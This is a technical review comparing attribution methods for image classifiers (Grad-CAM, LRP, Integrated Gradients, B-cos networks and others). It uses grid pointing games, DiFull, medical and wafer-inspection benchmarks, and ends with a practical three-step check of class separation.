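Grad-CAM usually locates objects better than the input gradient does, but it explains only the network's last layers, which is an easier task. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) called such comparisons unfair and instead applied every method at the same layers. Rao and colleagues later extended the comparison to larger networks and to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

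### The grid test

They used the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021. The tester joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid and requests a map for each class. The network must have classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence, so most of the evidence for a class should lie in its own cell. If $A^+(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ with negative values set to zero, the score for cell $i$ is

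$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cell }i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{grid}}A^+(p)} .$$

Suppose each cell has only two pixels and the map for "cat" is as follows.

| Cell | First pixel | Second pixel | Positive attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Dog | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Car | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Boat | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The positive values add up to 10, and those in the cat's cell add up to 5, so the score is 0.5. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

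If a method returns the same map for all four classes, its four scores are shares of a single map, so they add up to 1 and average exactly 0.25, no matter how good the map looks. The grid therefore tests class separation directly. The ordinary pointing game is much more lenient. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a random point would have landed inside the object's box about 61% of the time.

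### Disconnecting the cells

The convolutional layers process the whole grid, and the network then averages the results into one logit per class, so any cell can influence any logit. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering parts of either dog affected the logit for the first breed. A map that marked both dogs would have lost points even though it was correct.

Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, DiFull, which sends each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classifier. Pixels in the other cells can't affect that classifier's logits, so any attribution they receive must be wrong. The top-left and bottom-right cells contain different photographs of the same class, which reveals whether a method marks everything resembling the class, including a photograph that had no influence on the logit.

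DiFull is a weak test of gradient methods because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Even guided backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the class, gets a nearly perfect score. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient.

### What changed at the same layer

The larger study tested 12 methods on VGG19 and ResNet152, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. These came from 500 grids with all four cells scored in the ordinary test, and from 1,000 grids with only the two cells of the repeated class scored in DiFull. Rao and colleagues drew the maps at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. The table summarises the main results.

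| Method | Ordinary grid, input | Ordinary grid, last layer | DiFull, usual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | poor | similar to Grad-CAM | nearly perfect |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | poor | poor | nearly perfect |
| LRP with well-chosen rules | good | good | nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | poor | good | marks both copies of the class |
| Occlusion | weaker than at the last layer | good | nearly perfect |
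| RISE | poor | poor | poor |

The results for Integrated Gradients and for gradient times input support the objection. At the pixels, their positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. At the last layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM. On the seven networks tested, their scores rose steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM's stayed low until near the last layer.

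On ResNet152, however, the agreement at the last layer follows from algebra. Gradient times input is HiResCAM without the final ReLU, and HiResCAM matches Grad-CAM at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, such as ResNet152. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map as gradient times input, because the logit is a linear function of the last layer's activations. The grid score ignores negative values, so the three methods must score almost the same. On VGG19, the agreement is an experimental finding, because fully connected layers and ReLUs follow the last convolution.

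The plain gradient and guided backpropagation still scored poorly at the last layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain everything. In most of the networks, global average pooling makes their maps there uniform, which gives a score of 0.25. Rao and colleagues also discarded the signs for these two methods. A late layer therefore helps only if the method combines the gradient with the activations or uses the class signal in some other way.

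### Grad-CAM's impossible attribution

In DiFull, Grad-CAM often marked the second copy of the class, which could not have influenced the output. This happens because Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel. For example, a channel might have an activation of 3 on each of two dogs, with a gradient of 2 at the connected dog and 0 in the other three cells. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.5, so each dog gets 1.5 and the score is 0.5. LayerCAM doesn't average the gradient, so the connected dog gets 6, the other gets 0, and the score is 1.

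In an ordinary ResNet, this error can't occur at the last layer, because global average pooling treats every position alike and both dogs raise the logit. The error matters more for networks that treat positions differently, as VGG's fully connected layers can. If such a network had learned to use a hospital's label only in the top-left corner of an X-ray, Grad-CAM might also highlight an identical label elsewhere.

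### Why LRP did well at the pixels

LRP was the only method that covered every layer and still scored well on the ordinary grid at the input. The successful version used the ε rule in the fully connected layers and the positive rule in nearly all the convolutional layers. Its success seems to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' proof that the positive rule tends to lose the class signal.

Rao and colleagues' explanation resolves most of the conflict. The ε rule already separates the cells at the last convolutional layer. The positive rule, used for the rest of the backward pass, preserves the sign of relevance, so a cell that is mostly positive at that layer stays mostly positive at the pixels. In a photograph of a cat beside a dog, relevance can mix between the animals after a few layers, but in a grid it would have to spread much further to reach the wrong cell.

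They tested this with the γ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. LRP located the cells poorly at the input with γ at 0.01 or below, but did well with γ at 0.1 or above. The good maps therefore depend on suppressing negative contributions in the middle of the network, so they leave out part of what those layers compute. Although these maps nominally cover every layer, their information about the class comes mainly from the top layers.

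Rao and colleagues also made the positive rule fail DiFull without changing the network's outputs. They added two units that collect activations from the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives 5 from the correct cell, 95 from one new unit and −95 from the other. The total is still 5, but the positive rule now sends 95% of the relevance to cells that have no influence. Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such units, but the example shows that a map can depend on a network's implementation as well as on what the network computes.

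### Blurring the finished map

Rao and colleagues also reduce noise by blurring the map. In the two-pixel example, replacing both values in each cell with their average gives 2 for the cat, 0 for the dog, −0.5 for the car and 0 for the boat. All the positive attribution is now in the cat's cell, so the score rises from 0.5 to 1. Blurring helps here because negative values cancel the positive ones in the wrong cells, while the cat's cell has a positive total.

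There is a theoretical reason to expect this in a ReLU network without biases, where gradient times input, summed over all pixels, equals the logit. If each part of the network's output depends mainly on a small region of the image, the sum over that region approximates the region's contribution. The sum can be informative even if the values for individual pixels are noisy.

On VGG19, blurred Integrated Gradients at the input beat Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients covered the whole network. The widest blur was 257 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, on a grid 448 pixels across. Rao and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the blurred methods' grid scores and Grad-CAM's.

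| Width of blur | Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | Integrated Gradients, ResNet152 | Gradient times input, VGG19 | Gradient times input, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 33 pixels | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 pixels | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 pixels | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 pixels | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A high correlation means that the two methods succeed and fail on the same images. Their maps can still differ, though they look alike in the published examples from VGG19.

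The experiment also provides evidence missing from FORGrad's tests, which did not compare classes. On VGG19, the coarse part of an Integrated Gradients map clearly carries class information. Like FORGrad, the blur removes fine detail. A 129-pixel blur has a standard deviation of 32 pixels, which is as wide as a Grad-CAM cell on a ResNet.

Blurring gradient times input barely helped on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which VGG19 lacks. It shifts a channel's values to centre them on zero. If a feature has strengths of 3 and 1 in two places and the mean is 2, the network passes on 1 and −1. With a positive weight, the weaker instance now seems to count against the class, and the biases have to offset this. When they repeated the test on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, a wider blur no longer improved the results systematically. Integrated Gradients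 still benefited from blurring on ResNet18, possibly because it measures changes from a baseline and the centring shifts the image and the baseline equally.

### What a good grid score leaves out

Real photographs don't contain four unrelated scenes with sharp borders between them, and the networks never trained on such images. The test uses only photographs that the networks classify almost perfectly. Its results may therefore be a poor guide to how the methods perform on a half-hidden cat or an image that the network gets wrong. The score also doesn't depend on where the attribution falls within a cell, so a map that marks only the sky above the cat can score 1.

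In the maps with the worst scores, Rao and colleagues often found attribution in other cells, on features that resembled the target class. As with the two dogs, the network may well have used those features.

The same map can also do well on one test and badly on another. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, ran 12 methods on four convolutional networks and a vision transformer, again at both the input and the last layer. They added noise to each image 100 times and kept only the pixels that were consistently among the most salient. On a ResNet-18, the gradient and guided backpropagation at the last layer located the right cell no better than chance, yet deleting the pixels they marked sharply reduced the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the regular, grid-like pattern of these maps, since deleting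 evenly spaced parts of an image can disrupt a classifier wherever the object is.

Anani and colleagues' results otherwise agree with much of the earlier study. Grad-CAM and its relatives did worse than chance at the input, and most methods did well at the last layer. The clear exception is RISE, which was poor in Rao and colleagues' tests but among the best in theirs. The scoring may explain the difference. Suppose a map has a value of 1.2 throughout the correct cell and 1 elsewhere. The correct cell's share of positive attribution is only $1.2/4.2\approx0.29$, but the most salient quarter of pixels lies entirely in that cell. Anani and colleagues counted only the most salient pixels, so this map would score 1.

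How the classifier is trained also affects the score. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Probe* that adding the same vector to the final weights of every class raises all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the grid score. If the four cells contribute 6, 0, 0 and 0 to the cat logit and the added vector contributes 2 in each cell, the contributions become 8, 2, 2 and 2, and the grid score falls from 1 to 0.57. In their example, LRP scored 65.7% with one final layer and 11.9% with an equivalent one.

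The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and penalises a shift that raises all the logits. Gairola and colleagues froze several pretrained ResNet-50s and trained only a final linear layer, once with each loss. Switching from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy raised LRP's grid score from 52% to 92% on a network pretrained with DINO and from 19% to 51% on one pretrained with CLIP, which uses pairs of images and captions. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on these ordinary networks.

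This complicates any ranking of methods based on a single network. It is also another argument for contrastive maps. The added vector contributes equally to the cat and dog logits, so subtracting one set of contributions from the other removes its effect, which can still affect a map for a single logit.

### Networks built to be explained

All the methods so far take the network as given. B-cos networks instead change the network so that a simple map covering every layer is easier to read. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace the usual weighted sum in each unit with

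$$\hat w^Tx\;\left|\cos(x,\hat w)\right|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length 1. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B=2$, the unit responds weakly unless its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input.

The input $(3,4)$ has length 5. A unit with weights $(0.6,0.8)$ points in the same direction and outputs 5. A unit with weights $(1,0)$ has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs only $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, and the output is largest when the weights point in the same direction as the input. The weights therefore come to resemble the patterns the network detects.

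For any one image, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the product of these matrices summarises the whole network. If $W_c(x)$ is the row for class $c$, the logit and the map are

$$S_c(x)=W_c(x)\cdot x,\qquad \text{map}_c=W_c(x)\odot x .$$

The convolutional versions have no biases, so the map adds up to the logit exactly. The formula is the same as gradient times input for a ReLU network without biases. In a B-cos network, however, $W_c(x)$ isn't quite the gradient, because it leaves out how the cosine factors change with the image. DAVE makes a similar omission for ordinary transformers.

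*B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced the idea and found that these built-in maps got higher grid scores on the B-cos versions than any attribution method did on the original networks. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converted existing networks by setting $B=2$, removing the biases and continuing the training. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18 on 3×3 grids, where chance is 11%.

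| Network | Accuracy | Grid score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Converted, biases kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Converted, biases removed | 71.5% | 87.6% |

All four scores are for the same kind of map, so the gain comes from the network. Removing the biases accounts for much of the gain, but probably isn't enough by itself, because Grabska-Barwińska had removed the biases from an ordinary ResNet-50 without getting better maps.

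For most of the 12 networks that Arya and colleagues converted, accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less. The largest drop was from 80.9% to 77.3%, for a ResNet-50 trained with an improved recipe. Across these networks, conversion raised the grid score by 33 to 71 points.

Vision transformers need a modified test because attention connects all the patches, so an artificial grid disturbs every layer. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Böhle and colleagues therefore run the transformer on overlapping crops of normal size, and use 2×2 grids to save time. In a separate test of a B-cos transformer, Wróbel and colleagues report scores of 79.7% for the network's built-in map, 55.7% for gradient times input and 84.0% for DAVE. Even a network designed to be interpretable can therefore benefit from a better attribution method. These scores aren't directly comparable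 with Arya and colleagues', because Wróbel and colleagues describe theirs as based on the map's highest point.

On the grid test, B-cos networks largely avoid the trade-off between coverage and class separation. But Schiele is an author of nearly all these studies, so one group developed both the networks and much of the evidence for them. Walter and colleagues used the grid test independently of this group, but they did not include B-cos networks.

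Conversion also doesn't explain the original classifier. If a hospital converts a network that has been misreading scans, the new maps show what the converted network relies on, and the further training may have removed the original fault or introduced another.

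## Choosing between class-specific and class-agnostic maps

Few people can retrain a classifier just to get better maps, so most have to pick a method for the network they already have. The choice depends on what they want to know. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, explaining why the network predicted "cat" and not "dog" requires a class-specific map. Finding which parts of the photograph the network used may not, because those parts can include both animals. Which pixels belong to the cat is a question about the photograph rather than the network, but segmentation scores measure how well a map answers it.

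A saliency map can accurately show what the network relied on even when it misses the object. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* describes a search for photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly for the wrong reason. The researchers kept those where the network was confident, the peak of the Grad-CAM map missed the object, and restoring the most salient pixels to a blurred copy quickly raised the class score. The last condition makes it less likely that the map was simply inaccurate. Some of the maps for "person" highlighted a horse or a motorbike. The network also predicted "person" for a photograph that contained only a motorbike, which suggests that these maps were right about the network, although a segmentation score would count them as failures.

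The same researchers tested whether maps give low scores to things the network ignores. They pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained networks to classify the scene, so the object should matter less than the scenery it covers. On a ResNet-50, the plain gradient gave the object a higher score than the scenery in only 0.5% of images, against 9% for Grad-CAM and 20% for contrastive excitation backpropagation. The gradient is worse than both at separating classes, so a method can be poor for one purpose and good for another. However, the rankings changed with the dataset and training settings.

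### Several objects or findings

A class-agnostic map is little help when an image contains several objects and the user asks about one of them. This is often the case with medical scans, since one chest X-ray can show an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a pacemaker.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) tested seven methods on ten such findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and a separate group of radiologists also outlined them as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally gave the best results, but its overlap with the first two radiologists' outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the benchmark group's, and its peak fell inside those outlines 29.4% less often.

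Results varied widely around the average. For lung lesions, which are often small, the overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists', but for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it was 56.1% better. The network detected support devices such as tubes almost perfectly, yet the peak of the map fell on them only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is the cause. Its 14×14 cells cover an X-ray about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell is more than 140 pixels wide. They also point out that it's impossible to tell from a low score alone whether the method or the network is at fault.

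They scored each finding separately and did not check whether two findings on one X-ray got different maps. Eigen-CAM, one of their seven methods, would almost certainly fail such a check because it extracts the main pattern in the activations without using the class. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps of this kind barely change when the final classifier's weights are random. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that even Grad-CAM can give ambiguous maps when a network predicts several labels from the same feature maps.

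Subtracting one finding's map from another's would remove some of this ambiguity. But subtraction can hide faults that affect both findings, so looking at an ordinary map for each finding first is safer.

### One condition or pattern

Class separation matters less when an image contains evidence for only one class, which is why Sixt and colleagues think a class-agnostic map may be enough for Alzheimer's disease. It might not be enough for a scan that also showed signs of a stroke. Even a single object can contain evidence for two classes. In Brocki and colleagues' scans, some parts of a lung nodule suggested a benign diagnosis and others a malignant one.

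*Beyond Occlusion* (2025) compares saliency methods on a network that classifies prostate tissue. When the researchers removed the most salient features, all the CAM methods did significantly better than occlusion and composite LRP. The gradient-based CAM maps also agreed best with pathologists' annotations and needed only a single pass, while occlusion needed many. Class separation probably explains little of these differences, since the network detected only one disease.

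Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout, which ignores the class. The images were 64×64 maps showing which chips failed on a silicon wafer. The 172,950 labelled maps fall into nine classes, such as a ring or a scratch of failed chips, and about 85% have no defect pattern.

They trained four networks from scratch, three times each. Two were convolutional networks, a ResNet18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet121. The other two were transformers, the standard ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny, whose grid shrinks with depth as in a convolutional network. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the others. To compare the maps, they set pixels to zero from most to least salient and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, where lower is better. Over the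 three runs, rollout averaged 0.211, while Grad-CAM averaged between 0.432 and 0.525 on the other three networks, although ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier.

The next table gives results from one run of each network, with several controls. The last column shows how well the networks, pretrained on ImageNet, detected defective products in MVTec AD, a collection of industrial photographs.

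| Network and method | Wafers | Wafers, random order | Wafers, RISE | Wafers, blurring instead of zeros | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did no better than removing pixels at random. Its ResNet18 maps had nearly the same blob in the same corner for every wafer. The cause may be a coarse final grid. Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2×2 cells for images this small, and standard versions of the convolutional networks also shrink an image by a factor of 32. Rollout, by comparison, had 256 patches.

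Jia and colleagues argue that the grid can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM did just as badly on ViT-Tiny (0.492), where it had the same patches as rollout. This control is weaker than it looks because they took the map from the last block, and the example they show is blank. Wall and colleagues explain that the patch tokens in that block may have no gradient. A better control would use the tokens that enter the last attention layer, as CDAM does.

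Covering more layers did help rollout. Attention from the last block alone scored 0.367, against 0.211 for all twelve blocks.

A class-agnostic map can show which pixels matter when each image has one pattern. The test did not measure class separation, because it used only the predicted class. Rollout's lead disappeared when pixels were blurred instead of set to zero, and on MVTec AD rollout came last. Yet rollout's maps there overlapped most with the marked defects (0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM), so they were better at showing where the defect was than what the network relied on. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score describes the combination of network, method and way of removing pixels, not the method alone.

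### Networks without class labels

A network trained without labels, such as DINO, turns an image into an embedding (a list of numbers) and has no class logits to explain. Its attention maps may be enough for someone who wants to know what the network responds to.

To ask about a class, the user has to create a score for it. If $z(x)$ is the image's embedding and $\bar z_{\text{cat}}$ is the average embedding of a few cat photographs, their cosine similarity

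$$S_{\text{cat}}(x)=\frac{z(x)\cdot\bar z_{\text{cat}}}{\|z(x)\|\,\|\bar z_{\text{cat}}\|}$$

can replace the logit in any gradient-based method. The resulting map shows what makes the image similar to those photographs. If the cats were all on sofas, it may highlight a sofa. Another option is to train a linear classifier on the embeddings, but as Gairola and colleagues found, the map can then depend heavily on how the user trained that classifier.

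### Finding all the usable evidence

A doctor may want to see every sign of disease on a scan, whether or not a particular classifier used it. *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) explains why an ordinary saliency map can't show all of them. Suppose every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with the same accuracy, and a correct map for either would leave out half the evidence.

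Their method trains a separate network to draw a mask $m(x)$ over everything that any good classifier could use:

$$m=\arg\max_{m'}\;\mathbb E_f\big[S(m',f)\big].$$

The average is over classifiers $f$, with more weight on those that can still classify the masked images. The score $S$ is high when the mask is small and leaves the classifier's prediction uncertain. In practice, the classifier and the mask network train in turn. The classifier trains on whole images and on images with the masked pixels removed, so it learns to use whatever evidence is left. The mask network then learns to remove that evidence too. The mask network also trains against saved earlier versions of the classifier, so it can't succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single version.

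Żołna and colleagues used the masks to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. The boxes were wrong 36.1% of the time, compared with 53.5% when the researchers trained the same mask network with one fixed classifier. The method also worked on classes left out of training. Its error across all classes was 40.0% when trained on half of them and 36.9% when trained on all of them.

These masks describe the image rather than a classifier, so they can't be used to check one. If both the lungs and a hospital label reveal a diagnosis, the mask should cover both, and the user won't learn which one the classifier relied on. The mask also takes no class as input, so a scan with two diseases gets one map. Żołna and colleagues give medical imaging as a motivation, but they tested the method only on ImageNet.

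### The methods compared

The table lists the main methods. "Partly" means that the map changes with the class but noise makes the difference hard to use.

| Method | Class-specific? | Layers covered | Typical flaw | Cost per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Partly | All | Noise | One backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Disputed | All | Depends on the noise level | One pass per noisy copy |
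| Integrated Gradients | Partly | All | Depends on the baseline image | One pass per step |
| Guided backpropagation, RectGrad | Hardly | All | Keeps the image's details for any class | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | On many networks | Those after the last convolution | Coarse grid | Part of a backward pass |
| HiResCAM, LayerCAM | Varies | Those after the chosen layer | LayerCAM ignores negative gradients | Part of a backward pass |
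| Score-CAM | On many networks | Those after the last convolution | Coarse grid, slow | One run per channel |
| LRP, positive rule | Hardly | All | Marks every conspicuous object | One backward pass |
| LRP, composite rules | Depends on the network | All, but the class signal comes mainly from the top | Sensitive to the choice of rules | One backward pass |
| CLRP, SGLRP | Yes | All | Noise, hides shared evidence | One or two backward passes |
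| CASE | Yes | Those after the last convolution | Can delete useful evidence | A few partial backward passes |
| FullGrad | Hardly | All, though most terms cover only later layers | Drops the signs | One backward pass |
| Attribution guided factorization | Yes, in published examples | All | Unclear which part separates classes | One backward pass plus a factorization per layer |
| Attention rollout | No | All attention layers, not the classifier | Noise from early layers | One forward pass |
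| Chefer and colleagues' method | Yes | All blocks | Can turn evidence against a class into evidence for it | One backward pass |
| CDAM | Yes | Last attention layer and classifier | Omits earlier blocks | Part of a backward pass |
| DAVE | Yes | All | Omits the pixels' effect on attention | About 50 passes |
| Occlusion, RISE | Yes | All | Unnatural test images | Up to thousands of runs |
| B-cos map | Yes | All | Explains only a B-cos network | One pass, after extra training |
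| Classifier-agnostic mask | No | None | Doesn't explain a given classifier | One pass, after training a mask network |

The slow methods are sometimes practical. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM about eight times slower than gradient-based methods, which hardly matters for ten images. RISE was by far the best method on the wafers, using 4,000 runs per image, but on MVTec AD it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks tested with Grad-CAM. Its maps can also spread well beyond the object. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, the peak of RISE's map fell on the object as often as Grad-CAM's (75%), but only 22% of its salient area lay on the object, against 58% for Grad-CAM.

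### Checking a method on a particular network

Results vary so much between networks that a published ranking is only a starting point. The three-step check below needs images that each contain two classes the network recognises, such as a cat and a dog.

1. **Compare three classes.** For each image, compute maps for the cat, the dog and an absent class such as an airliner. Keep the signs, and correlate each pair of maps. Then compute the cat map again after an invisible change to the pixels and correlate it with the original. If the cat and dog maps are as similar as the two cat maps, the method is not separating the classes. The airliner map should not closely match either animal's map. A strongly negative correlation is also a warning, because the maps may differ only in sign. Sixt and colleagues allowed for this in their randomisation test by also comparing each map with the inverted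 version of the other.

2. **Repeat at two depths.** Apply the same method at the input and at the last layer that still has a grid. If the maps differ only at the late layer, the class signal faded on the way down, and the user should either accept the coarser map or try another backward rule. If they are alike at both depths, try two less similar classes before rejecting the method, since the network may use the same features for both animals.

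3. **Remove the salient pixels.** Cover the top tenth of the cat map and record how far both logits fall. Do the same with the dog map, and with a map from an unrelated image as a control.

The results of the third step might look like this.

| Area covered | Fall in cat logit | Fall in dog logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the cat map | 5 | 1 |
| Top of the dog map | 1 | 4 |
| Top of an unrelated map | 1 | 1 |

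Covering the tenth of the image picked using the cat map lowers the cat logit by 4 more than covering the tenth picked using the dog map. With a class-agnostic method, both maps give the same pixels, so the difference is exactly zero. The control shows how much of the fall comes from covering any tenth of the image.

Repeating this step with different fillings, such as grey and blurred pixels, is worthwhile because changing the filling reversed the ranking on the wafers. Testing several sizes of covered area also helps, since *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* shows a partly restored photograph of an aeroplane in which a few more pixels raised the class probability from almost zero to almost one.

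The removal step can't replace the other two. Sixt and colleagues note that guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did equally badly in a well-known version that retrains the network after removing pixels, although only guided backpropagation loses class information.

Published maps should be accompanied by the settings used to produce them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the noise level and number of samples for SmoothGrad and the propagation rules for LRP. It also advises checking that maps remain stable across hospitals, because a method that passes tests on one hospital's slides may fail on another's.
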